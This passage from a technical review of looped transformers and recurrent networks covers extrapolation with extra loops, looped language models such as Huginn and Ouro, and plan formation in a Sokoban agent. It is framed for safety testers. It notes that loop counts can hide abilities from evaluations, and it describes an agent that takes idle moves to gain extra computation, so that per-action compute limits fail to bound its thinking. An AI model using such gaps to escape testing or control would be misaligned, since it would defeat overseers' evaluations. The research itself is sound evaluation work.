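On some tasks, a network fails if its state stops changing. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, trained looped transformers on Rule 30, which updates a row of cells step by step, like the earlier Rule 110 example. Each loop had to carry out one step, so the state had to keep changing. After training on 1 to 12 steps, the plain network's accuracy collapsed between steps 18 and 31. They then multiplied the old state by 0.9 in every loop before adding the new update, and changed nothing else. This version got more than 99% of rows exactly right at step 60.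 The multiplier shrinks small errors without stopping the computation, halving an error in 6 loops instead of 39. Larger errors can persist. In about half the cases where a disturbance flipped some cells, the network went back to applying the rule correctly, but to the wrong row.

### How many positions each loop solves

If a network works through its input piece by piece, the number of loops it needs should depend on how much of the input it processes in each loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, using a generalisation of the prefix-sum task. Each input symbol stands for a way of rearranging a few objects, and at every position the network must output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far.

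The networks that learned the task solved it from the beginning of the input to the end, and the solved stretch grew by a constant number of positions v with each loop. This number closely followed the training setup. With inputs of length n_train and T_train loops in training,

v ≈ n_train / T_train

When the task was to track rearrangements of four objects, networks trained with two loops per position solved 0.51 positions per loop, and networks trained with one loop per position solved 1.00. Networks trained with one loop for every two or four positions solved 2.00 and 4.00. The networks learned to work just fast enough to finish within the loops they had in training, even where a faster method exists in principle. Zhang and colleagues call this the budget law. Ordinary transformers, which do not reuse their layers, learn a method for these tasks that combines many positions in parallel.

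The law holds only within limits that vary by task. On the simpler task of telling odd from even, networks never slowed below about one position per loop, however many loops they had in training. On a task with 60 rearrangements, they processed only about 2.5 positions per loop when the setup required four. Zhang and colleagues observed the law but did not prove that training must produce it.

The next table shows the percent accuracy, averaged over all positions, for inputs of 32 symbols. The first two networks were trained with a tight budget of around eight loops for an input this long, and the third with one loop per position.

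| Task | 4 loops | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging four objects | 38 | 69 | 95 | 97 | 91 | 85 | 78 |
| Adding on a 60-hour clock | 53 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 45 | 12 | 5 |
| Rearranging five objects | 13 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 78 | 99 | – |

The third row almost exactly matches the prediction that each loop solves one position, with a quarter of the input solved after eight loops and half after sixteen. In the first row, eight loops leave many of the late positions unsolved, even though the input is no longer than those in training. Sixteen loops solve them, but going beyond 24 makes some of them wrong again. On the clock task, almost the only effect of extra loops is to make the results worse.

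Zhang and colleagues used the law to decide when to stop. They measured v on inputs of the training length, then ran the network for n/v loops on an input of length n. This was nearly as accurate as using the best loop count, which they found by trying them all. With 64 symbols, however, the four-object networks never averaged more than 66% accuracy, because the solved stretch stopped growing reliably before it reached the end.

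The law predicts when the last position will be solved, but not whether the network will keep the answers. Zhou and colleagues had looped transformers follow the rules of a small machine through 32 steps, and found that keeping the answers depends on which outputs are checked during training. One version checked only the last position of each input, at the loop where it should first be correct. These models gave a correct final answer in every test at loop 32, but in only 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64.

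In another version, training gave the same amount of feedback but checked one randomly chosen position per example, again after the last loop. These models kept 99.8% of their final answers at loop 64. Position 5, for example, is solved at loop 5, so if training checks it at loop 32, the model has to keep the answer for 27 loops. Training doesn't teach a model to preserve answers if it only checks answers that the model can produce at the last loop.

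### Starting from a different state

Bansal and colleagues' networks with input recall still solved the original maze after their internal state was replaced with that of another maze. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) made this property precise and linked it to the benefit of extra iterations. A network is path independent on an input if it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. For example, repeatedly replacing x by (x + 1)/2 leads towards 1 from any starting value, so more steps bring x closer to 1. If the rule instead replaces x by x + 1, the result depends on both the starting value and the number of steps. The long-run behaviour may also be a repeating cycle, like the one Knutson and colleagues found in the maze network.

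To measure the property, Anil and colleagues run the network on two inputs until it stops making progress, then run it again on each input, starting from the other input's final state. The score measures how closely the direction of each input's new final state matches that of its old one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, even from starting states optimised to cause errors. A network with a score of 0.32 was 87% accurate from its normal starting state and 0% accurate from the states optimised to cause errors.

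The correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also changed the property directly. They retrained twelve prefix-sum networks with random noise as the starting state for half of the examples, and separately retrained them with a random number of iterations. Both changes raised the score and improved accuracy on longer strings. Penalizing the networks for reaching the same state from different starts lowered both the score and the accuracy.

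Zhang and colleagues later tested the path-independence score as a predictor and got much poorer results. They trained 16 networks with the same settings on each of three tasks, and ranked them by how well they handled inputs two to four times as long as those in training. The score was only weakly related to this ranking on two tasks, and on the third, networks with higher scores did worse. However, many of the networks on the third task had never learned it, and Anil and colleagues made their claim only about networks that fit their training data. A network that stops early can reach the same wrong answer from any starting point, so the score is informative only once we know that the network can do the task.

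### The same training, different outcomes

Looped transformers trained with identical settings can differ widely in how well they handle problems longer than those in training. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. They repeated the training 32 times, changing only the random initial parameters and the order of the examples. The networks did about equally well on short numbers, but some remained accurate well beyond the training lengths while others failed almost immediately. The differences persisted when only the initial parameters varied, and also when only the order of examples varied.

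Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the number of loops always matching the number of digits in training. A network trained this way can learn a computation that is right only at that loop. They tried two ways to break this match. The first adds or subtracts up to five loops at random. The second, RL-Halting, learns when to stop. After each loop, a small additional layer gives the probability of stopping there. The training algorithm draws a stopping point from these probabilities, corrects the network's answer only at that point, and makes stopping points with low error more likely in future. A small bonus for randomness keeps the choice from becoming fixed.

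The table gives the average accuracy on long inputs, in percent, with the standard deviation between runs. Accuracy is measured at the best loop count for each example, which can only be found by checking against the correct answer.

| Task | Loops equal to length | Up to five more or fewer | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22.1 ± 9.9 | 30.9 ± 5.9 | 45.0 ± 2.7 |
| Nested brackets | 66.6 ± 33.3 | 88.2 ± 18.7 | 97.5 ± 3.6 |
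| Listing distinct symbols | 78.5 ± 17.5 | 73.2 ± 9.3 | 82.8 ± 3.3 |
| Copying the input | 68.7 ± 13.2 | 55.9 ± 8.5 | 43.2 ± 2.7 |

Learned stopping made the runs much more alike on every task, and more accurate on the first three. The advantage on those tasks remained when each network used its own stopping rule. On addition, the networks with learned stopping scored 39% and the length-matched networks 14%. On copying, the runs also agreed with one another, but the computation they shared extrapolated poorly.

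Randomness is apparently not essential. When Kuo and colleagues corrected the network's answer at every loop count in the ±5 range at once, the standard deviation on addition fell further, to 3.9 points. Their explanation is that corrections for neighbouring loop counts share a common part but differ in details that suit only one loop count, and that averaging cancels these details. The common part need not be a procedure that works on longer inputs, which is consistent with the result on copying.

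Zhang and colleagues saw an even sharper division between training runs. On the task with 60 rearrangements, only 8 of 22 runs learned to combine more than two symbols. But training with a much tighter loop budget worked in all four attempts that started from a successful run's parameters. The number of positions solved per loop doubled, roughly as the budget law predicts.

Safety evaluation results for one trained network may therefore not carry over to another trained with the same recipe. If a developer retrains a looped model with a new random seed, the new model could score the same at the usual loop count but behave quite differently at a higher one.

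### What a tester could measure

The most direct method is to run the network well past its training loop count on problems of known difficulty, and to record when each part of the answer becomes correct and whether it stays correct. Tests on inputs of the training length can also help. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of networks with identical settings, the share of the input that a network finished within its training loop count predicted its accuracy on longer inputs well, with rank correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.83 and 0.90 on the two rearrangement tasks and 0.58 on the odd-or-even task. The similarity between successive internal states did not reliably predict this accuracy, because many networks' states stop changing whether or not the network has learned a useful procedure.

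If the solved part grows steadily, the tester can use its growth rate to estimate how many loops a longer problem needs. If every part of the answer is already final and some are wrong, more loops are unlikely to help. The largest useful number of loops is harder to predict. Yang and colleagues could calculate it because they knew the training data and could describe the whole network with one number. For other networks, the tester has to look for it by running them longer.

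A tester with access to the internal state can also check whether the state's moves are shrinking fast enough for the remaining distance to stay below the margin. Without a reliable estimate of the margin, watching the outputs is safer. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), a study of small language models, concludes that a stopping rule should compare successive outputs, unless the model was trained with varying loop counts. In a model trained with two, three or four loops at random, the prediction error stayed flat over the range in which the state settled. Kuo and colleagues use a simple comparison of outputs, the share of answers that change from one loop to the next.

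Another test is to restart the network from several different states and check whether it reaches the same final state, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In Anil and colleagues' best prefix-sum networks, when different starts led to the same final state, the answer was usually right. The test could therefore flag doubtful answers to problems that nobody has solved, but it would miss errors like those of the maze network PI-Net, which sometimes settled on a wrong answer.

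## How far the effect carries over to language models

The networks in the previous sections each learned a single task. A language model learns from text on many subjects, and unlike mazes, most of the questions people ask it have no adjustable size. Looping could help such a model in three ways. A looped model might need fewer parameters than an ordinary model of equal ability, it might improve with each loop up to the number used in training, or it might keep improving beyond that number. There is good evidence for the first two, but very little for the third.

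### How Huginn and Ouro are built and trained

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that they trained on 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers P turn the text x into an internal representation e. A core R of four layers then runs r times, and two closing layers C turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token:

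e = P(x)

s_0 = random noise

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

The design borrows from the maze research. The core receives e again in every loop, which is input recall, and the random starting state encourages the path independence that Anil and colleagues studied. With 32 loops, the effective depth is 132 layers.

The loop count is drawn at random during training. Most draws fall below the average and a few lie far above it, so the core can't specialise in one number of loops. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues compute gradients through only the last eight loops, much as training with the progressive loss does for mazes.

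Ouro, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a simpler structure. It repeats its whole stack of layers, 24 in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. Each loop receives only the previous loop's output, without input recall. The researchers began training with eight loops but switched to four because the error spiked and the gradients oscillated. Training used 7.7 trillion tokens in total.

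Ouro produces a prediction after every loop, and a small exit gate estimates the probability of stopping there. The training error is the average of the errors after each loop, weighted by these probabilities. Because later predictions are usually better, the gate would soon put all its weight on the fourth loop if training didn't include a bonus for spreading the probabilities. In a separate stage, Zhu and colleagues trained only the gate to stop once another loop no longer noticeably reduces the error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model then scored 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always used four.

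Training with random loop counts makes a model more flexible but somewhat worse at predicting text. In *ARLoop*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models with either exactly four loops or a random number from one to four, then ran them all with four. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain for the next token, so lower is better. For models with 140 million parameters, perplexity was 16.07 with the fixed count and 16.52 with the best random schedule. For models with 370 million, it was 12.01 and 12.33.

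### Adding loops to an ordinary model

Developers can also add loops to a model that has already been through ordinary training, which costs far less than starting from scratch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, did this with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, by fine-tuning it on about 13 billion tokens. In an ordinary model, the early layers have learned to process word representations and the late layers to prepare the output. If the late layers' output returns to the early ones, they receive a kind of input they have never seen. UpLoop therefore repeats each middle layer on the spot before the signal moves on to the next. The first pass through a layer works as before, and learned gates weaken the later ones:

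h_r = h_{r−1} + g_r ⊙ F(h_{r−1})

Here F is the change that the layer normally makes to the state h, and the gate g_r is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale each component of that change. After training, the later passes changed the state 14–21% as much as the first pass did. Average accuracy on 20 tests was 51.90% without loops, 55.56% with two passes and 58.07% with three, compared with 54.60% for three passes without gates.

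A safety test of a downloadable model therefore does not cover the versions others can make from it. Someone who can afford a modest fine-tuning run can turn the model into a looped one that is several points more accurate.

*dLoop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds looping to LLaDA, a diffusion language model that starts from an answer with every token hidden and fills in several tokens at each step. The modified model runs six of LLaDA's 32 layers again before it commits to any tokens, and it uses input recall. Li and colleagues trained it equally often with zero, one, two and three extra loops. On 300 development problems, one extra loop raised accuracy from 88% to 93%. Much of the gain came from 43 problems on which the model had needed more than 32 steps, where accuracy rose from 70% to 88%. On these problems, the leading candidate for a token had often switched back and forth, and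 it switched less with the extra loop.

### How many parameters looping saves

The smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scores about as well as an ordinary model with four billion, and the larger one about as well as an ordinary model with eight billion. The smaller model solved 79% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 73% for Qwen3-4B, but it scored 67% on MMLU, compared with 73% for Qwen. These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looping.

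In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies. The models stored about two bits per parameter whether or not they looped (ran the same layers more than once). Looping did help when a model had to combine what it knew. In one task, models evaluated arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations without writing any intermediate steps. A model with three layers solved 11% of the longest expressions when it ran its layers once, and 92% when it ran them four times. A model with twelve different layers, which does as much computation as the three-layer model looped four times, solved 35%.

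Huginn shows a similar split. Training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues report scores for such a model, an early version of OLMo 2, after the same number of training tokens, 800 billion. OLMo scored 59% on MMLU and Huginn 31%. Both scored 28% on GSM8K, and on the harder MATH test Huginn scored 13% and OLMo 6%. The training texts differed here too, but the pattern fits the biography experiment, because MMLU depends heavily on stored facts.

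*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* puts a number on the saving. The study trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops at equal effective depth, and fitted the formula

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

L is the prediction error on new text, D is the number of training tokens, and r is the loop count. N_rec is the number of parameters inside the loop, N_once is the number outside it, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps compared with adding different blocks. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

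The fitted exponent is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block looped four times is therefore equivalent to 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks, and one looped eight times to about 2.6, but they take four and eight times as much computation as a single pass. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. Looping saves memory, but an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation predicts text better.

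The exponent depends on the design. It fell to 0.38 when gradients passed through only the later half of the loops, so Huginn's similar shortcut may have made its loops less useful than they could be. It rose to 0.65 when the loops passed on two parallel streams of information instead of one. The study found no consistent differences on mathematics and simple reasoning at its small training budgets, so it neither confirms nor refutes the advantage that Ouro showed in combining facts. It also trained each model with its own loop count, so its results don't show the effect of adding loops to a finished model.

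### Accuracy up to the trained loop count

The next table gives Huginn's accuracy in percent on four multiple-choice tests. SciQ contains simple science questions, ARC-Challenge contains harder school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Test | 1 loop | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
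| HellaSwag | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on SciQ has almost stopped rising after eight loops, while accuracy on MMLU only starts to rise between eight and 16. On all four tests, going from 16 to 32 loops changes accuracy by less than a percentage point. Geiping and colleagues describe the curve as an S-shape whose position depends on the task's difficulty. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, accuracy rose from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32. A version with averaged parameters reached 47% with 64 loops. According to Yao and colleagues, Huginn was trained with up to 64 loops, so none of these results is evidence of gains beyond the trained range.

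Huginn's low scores at one loop exaggerate the benefit of looping. Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on 180 billion tokens, less than a quarter of Huginn's total. It scored 73% on SciQ, while Huginn scored 47% with one loop. A looped model that stops early is interrupted partway through its computation, and does worse than a model that learned to finish in one pass. A fairer comparison uses Huginn with 32 loops, after the same 180 billion tokens of training. Huginn then scored 81% on SciQ and 10% on GSM8K, compared with 73% and 2% for the ordinary model, but it used much more computation.

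Loop counts are also a poor guide to which of two models is better. Yao and colleagues' largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters and three loops, beat Huginn with 32 loops on all eight tests they ran, despite training on fewer tokens. On GSM8K, it scored 63% against Huginn's 26%. In their design, each layer takes a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs instead of the plain sum.

Zhu and colleagues published results for Ouro with both fewer and more loops than the four used in training. The "Thinking" versions are fine-tuned to write long chains of thought. OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems.

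| Test and model | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1.4B | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| MMLU, 2.6B | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| HellaSwag, 2.6B | 68.9 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
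| OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2025, 2.6B Thinking | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the second loop, and the step from three to four is small everywhere.

### Running past the trained loop count

Beyond four loops, Ouro's multiple-choice scores stay level or slip by a few points. The larger Thinking model's scores drop much more, and at eight loops it solves about half as many competition problems as at four. A plausible reason is that small errors can accumulate over a chain of thought, which takes thousands of predictions that each build on the earlier ones, while a multiple-choice answer takes only one. Zhu and colleagues report that the models' refusal of harmful requests changes differently with the loop count, which a later section discusses.

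Three studies from late 2026 also tested models with loop counts not used in training. Chen and colleagues ran their model, trained with three passes per layer, with four passes, reusing the third pass's gates for the fourth. The average score over 20 tests rose only slightly, from 58.07% to 58.55%. Scores rose on all six programming tests, in one case from 60.3% to 64.8%, but fell on all five mathematics tests.

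A second version, trained with four passes, averaged 58.70%, hardly more than the untrained fourth pass. But on the AIME 2025 problems it scored 39.5%, compared with 36.6% for three passes and 34.7% for the untrained fourth. The fourth pass evidently helped with these problems only after the model had trained to use it.

Yao and colleagues found no benefit from extra loops even after training parameters specifically for them. In their design, each layer has a separate small set of parameters for each loop, which determines how the layer mixes earlier outputs. They took models trained with one to four loops, added new sets for loops five to eight, and trained only these sets on another 500 million tokens. Perplexity did not improve beyond four loops at either model size.

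The random schedule assigned four loops to more than half of the training sequences, so the models trained on less varied loop counts than the range suggests. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary web text, so a gain on a few hard passages would barely change it.

dLoop's accuracy peaked inside its trained range. On GSM8K it rose from 75.0% with no extra loops to 79.2% with two, and was 78.2% with three. With four and five extra loops, which the model had never used in training, it was 78.1% and 78.4%. MATH followed the same course, from 25.4% to a peak of 27.4% at two extra loops, and then 26.2%, 26.5% and 26.8%. Differences of about a point may be chance, but there is no sign of further improvement. The model does at least tolerate the additional loops, which the larger Ouro Thinking model does not.

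### Loops compared with longer written reasoning

A developer can spend extra computation on more loops per token or on more tokens. Geiping and colleagues see advantages in loops: the model needs no training examples of written reasoning, can work with a shorter text window, and may carry out reasoning that is hard to put into words. The available evidence still favours written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that when Huginn was instructed to answer GSM8K questions without showing its working, additional loops did not make up for the missing text. Huginn solved significantly more problems with written reasoning than without it, reaching 25% or 38% depending on how strictly the answer's format was scored.

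This result comes from one small model, Huginn, which had no special training to solve such problems without writing out its reasoning. The experiment also did not give the two methods equal computation. Geiping and colleagues left that comparison to future work, and none of the later studies discussed here makes it.

The methods also differ in how much they can lengthen a computation. Going from one loop to four makes the larger Ouro model's longest chain of computation four times as long, but accuracy stalls or falls beyond four loops. Writing 1,000 tokens before the answer makes the chain about 1,000 times as long, and Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples run to 32,000 tokens. Written steps also preserve intermediate results that the model can use when computing later tokens.

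In practice, models combine chains of thought with looped computation. The Thinking versions of Ouro write long chains of thought, but they need several loops per token to write good ones. With a single loop, the two versions score 2% and 19% on OlympiadBench, which shows that text does not replace the loops a model was trained with.

Loops also take up memory, and according to *LoopCoder-v2*, the separate records for every loop can rule out use on small devices. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can keep only the last loop's records while it generates its answer, which cuts this memory to a quarter and lowers accuracy on GSM8K from 78.9% to 78.8%. It still needs the records of all four loops while it processes the question.

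Looping also complicates reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to improve written reasoning. Standard software for fast text generation is built for models that send every token along the same path through the network, but a looped model may stop early on some tokens. Zhu and colleagues tried two workarounds, one of which fixed the number of loops at four, and neither improved on the fine-tuned model. They suspect that models this small had little left to gain.

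### Why the maze results look different

Bansal and colleagues trained their maze networks with at most 30 iterations, yet the networks still made use of about 2,000. Among the language models tested past their trained range, the clearest gain is half a point from one additional pass. The transformer architecture cannot fully explain this difference, because some of the small looped transformers in the previous section solved longer problems with more loops than they had in training.

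Part of the difference comes from the tests. The maze experiments made the problems larger and allowed more iterations to solve them, while the language experiments mostly kept the same questions, or the same kind of text, and only added loops. A maze network that has already solved a 9×9 maze gains nothing from 2,000 iterations either. To test depth extrapolation in a large language model, researchers would need questions that can be made to require more steps, such as by chaining more facts together, while the facts themselves stay familiar.

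The effect also depends on the type of problem. A larger maze needs more of the same operation, such as filling in dead ends, but a harder exam question may need a fact that the model never stored. Zhu and colleagues' biography experiment suggests that loops cannot supply such a fact. Training also puts less pressure on language models to learn a step that can be repeated indefinitely. When a model is trained with only three or four loops, each loop can take on a separate role, and the training does not penalise the model if a fifth loop would not help.

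Input recall, which accounted for most of the gain in large mazes, has made little difference in language models so far. Yao and colleagues tested one looped design at three loops, and perplexity was 16.55 with recall and 16.60 without it. But they tested only at the trained loop count, and recall had mattered most on mazes that needed far more loops than the model was trained with. Past their trained ranges, performance stayed level for dLoop, which has recall, and declined for Ouro, which lacks it, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to recall.

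The maze results suggest that safety testers should raise the loop count until accuracy stops improving. But the language models published so far usually perform best at or near the loop count used in training, and a large increase can hide an ability. A tester who ran the larger Ouro Thinking model with eight loops would record a score of 39% on OlympiadBench, although the model can score 76%.

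## A game-playing agent that plans better when given time

An agent's actions affect what it can do later, whereas a maze solver's wrong answer doesn't affect the next maze. The time an agent spends computing before it acts can therefore determine whether the task remains solvable. The most closely studied example is a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have located its plans in its internal state, altered them, and worked out much of how the network builds them.

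### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a family of networks called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) for such games. Most later work concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs them for three iterations before each move, with the same parameters each time. Each move therefore gets nine layers of sequential computation. The network receives the board again at every iteration (called input recall) and carries its internal state from one move to the next.

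Unlike many game-playing programs, DRC(3,3) has no model of the rules and no search procedure for trying out moves on one. It learns only from rewards, gaining points for solving a level and for each box on a target, and losing a small amount for every move. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A network with a built-in structure for simulating future moves solved 84%.

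### The thinking-time test

Guez and colleagues then tested whether the trained networks could benefit from more computing time. For up to ten steps at the start of a level, they replaced the network's action with one that does nothing, so the network kept receiving the same board while its state continued to develop. They ran five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts. Success improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose state is not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

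Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million parameters that they trained themselves. Six thinking steps, or 18 extra iterations, raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. This probably means percentage points, since they measure the effect elsewhere by subtracting one success rate from another. If so, the success rate rose from 77% without extra time to about 81%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 4.7% for a network that receives the first observation ten times, so the exact number of steps behind the figure is unclear.

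The gain comes partly from avoiding irreversible mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with the six extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early without them. In one such level, while pushing one box toward its target, it blocked another box from reaching its own. With the extra steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both.

More time did not always help. On medium levels, the success rate dropped slightly when the network took more than 16 thinking steps, an effect called overthinking. Among larger levels from other collections, the network solved one with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and needed 128 to solve another.

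### Reading the plan and changing it

The test shows that waiting helps, but not that the network plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network's internal state using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicts whether the agent will push a box off that square later in the level and, if so, in which direction. Its only input is the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, and it has 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution itself. It was far more accurate than a similar probe given the board directly.

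The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows leading from boxes to targets. In 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra iterations, and read the map after each one. The map became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. In their examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked.

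Taufeeque and colleagues could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. They also probed a feed-forward network that plays the same game but keeps no state between moves. They could read a plan from this network too, but the plan did not improve as the level went on, because the network computed it from scratch at every move.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups edited the plan and watched what the agent did. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the network's internal state to represent "never" along the short route and a first move onto the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90–99% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56–81%. With random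 changes of similar size, it did so in 28–34% of the walking cases and 4–32% of the box-pushing cases.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, trying to redirect single moves. Editing the planned direction of a box worked 49% of the time, or 82.5% when they counted success with any alternative direction that did not obviously trap the box. Editing the agent's own planned steps worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count, which suggests that the network mainly plans where the boxes go and fits the agent's steps to that plan. When the editing stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan, much as the maze networks with input recall recovered after their state was swapped.

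### Spending moves to gain computation

The designers fixed the number of iterations per move, but the agent can get more by making moves that achieve nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box, which they call pacing. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, so two billion moves of training should have removed the habit if it brought no benefit.

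They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves, when a wrong push can do the most damage. On hard levels, they compared cycles with ordinary play at the same point in other levels. The plan's accuracy score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% in ordinary play, so the agent tended to cycle when its plan was poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 in ordinary play.

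Giving the agent time to think also removed much of its pacing. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the agent just before a cycle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 or more moves were the same as those it would have made after the cycle.

They also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent did nothing instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about constant. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, so the retrained agents did not all play equally well.

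This is strong evidence that training favoured the delay because of the computation it provides, but weaker evidence that the agent represents that it is pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The network may simply have learned not to push a box until its plan is strong enough, and to walk around in the meantime.

Later experiments support the idea that an agent can spread its thinking over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban agents with and without a state that carries over between moves, at equal computation per move. Agents with a carried state did best with two to four layers, while agents without one kept benefiting from more, up to 16 layers at the largest budget. A two-layer agent began with a less complete plan than a four-layer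 one but caught up within a few moves. If an agent can take harmless actions first, then limiting its computation per action does not limit how much it computes before an important action.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) explain much of the planning from the network's parameters. Each of the three layers stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square of the board. Of these 96 channels, 59 hold intended paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

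To check the labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 58%, compared with 41% for a random 37 of the path channels and 11% for the 37 other channels. Directly editing the path channels controlled the agent's own walking with a success rate of 53%, compared with 21% for the earlier probes.

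The plan grows through kernels, small tables of weights that calculate a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. A box at the left end of an open corridor with a target at the right end shows how this works:

- The network marks "right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target.
- A forward kernel copies the mark one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Both do so repeatedly, until the two pieces of path meet.
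- At the box's neighbours, the target and the walls, negative values stop the path from growing further.

Other kernels start a turn by passing the mark from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path turns only when it cannot continue straight.

The same kernels also remove bad branches. In one 20×20 level, the path growing backward from the target went straight past a junction, turned and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which spread back along the branch and erased it. The other branch at the junction then grew and reached the box. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the bad branch survived, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the erasure in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones.

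When two routes are possible, the channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a slight advantage grows until only one direction is left. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and deleted the connections between the two competing channels. Both routes then stayed active.

On this account, more iterations help because a path grows by about one square per layer, so longer routes take longer to join up. The marks also fade as a path gets longer, which explains why the network failed on zig-zag levels of 16×16 or larger however long it ran. Multiplying the state-update weights by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25×25, but larger multipliers made the state chaotic. A tester who varied only the thinking time would have missed this ability and concluded that the network could not solve the larger levels.

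### Does the agent have a goal of its own?

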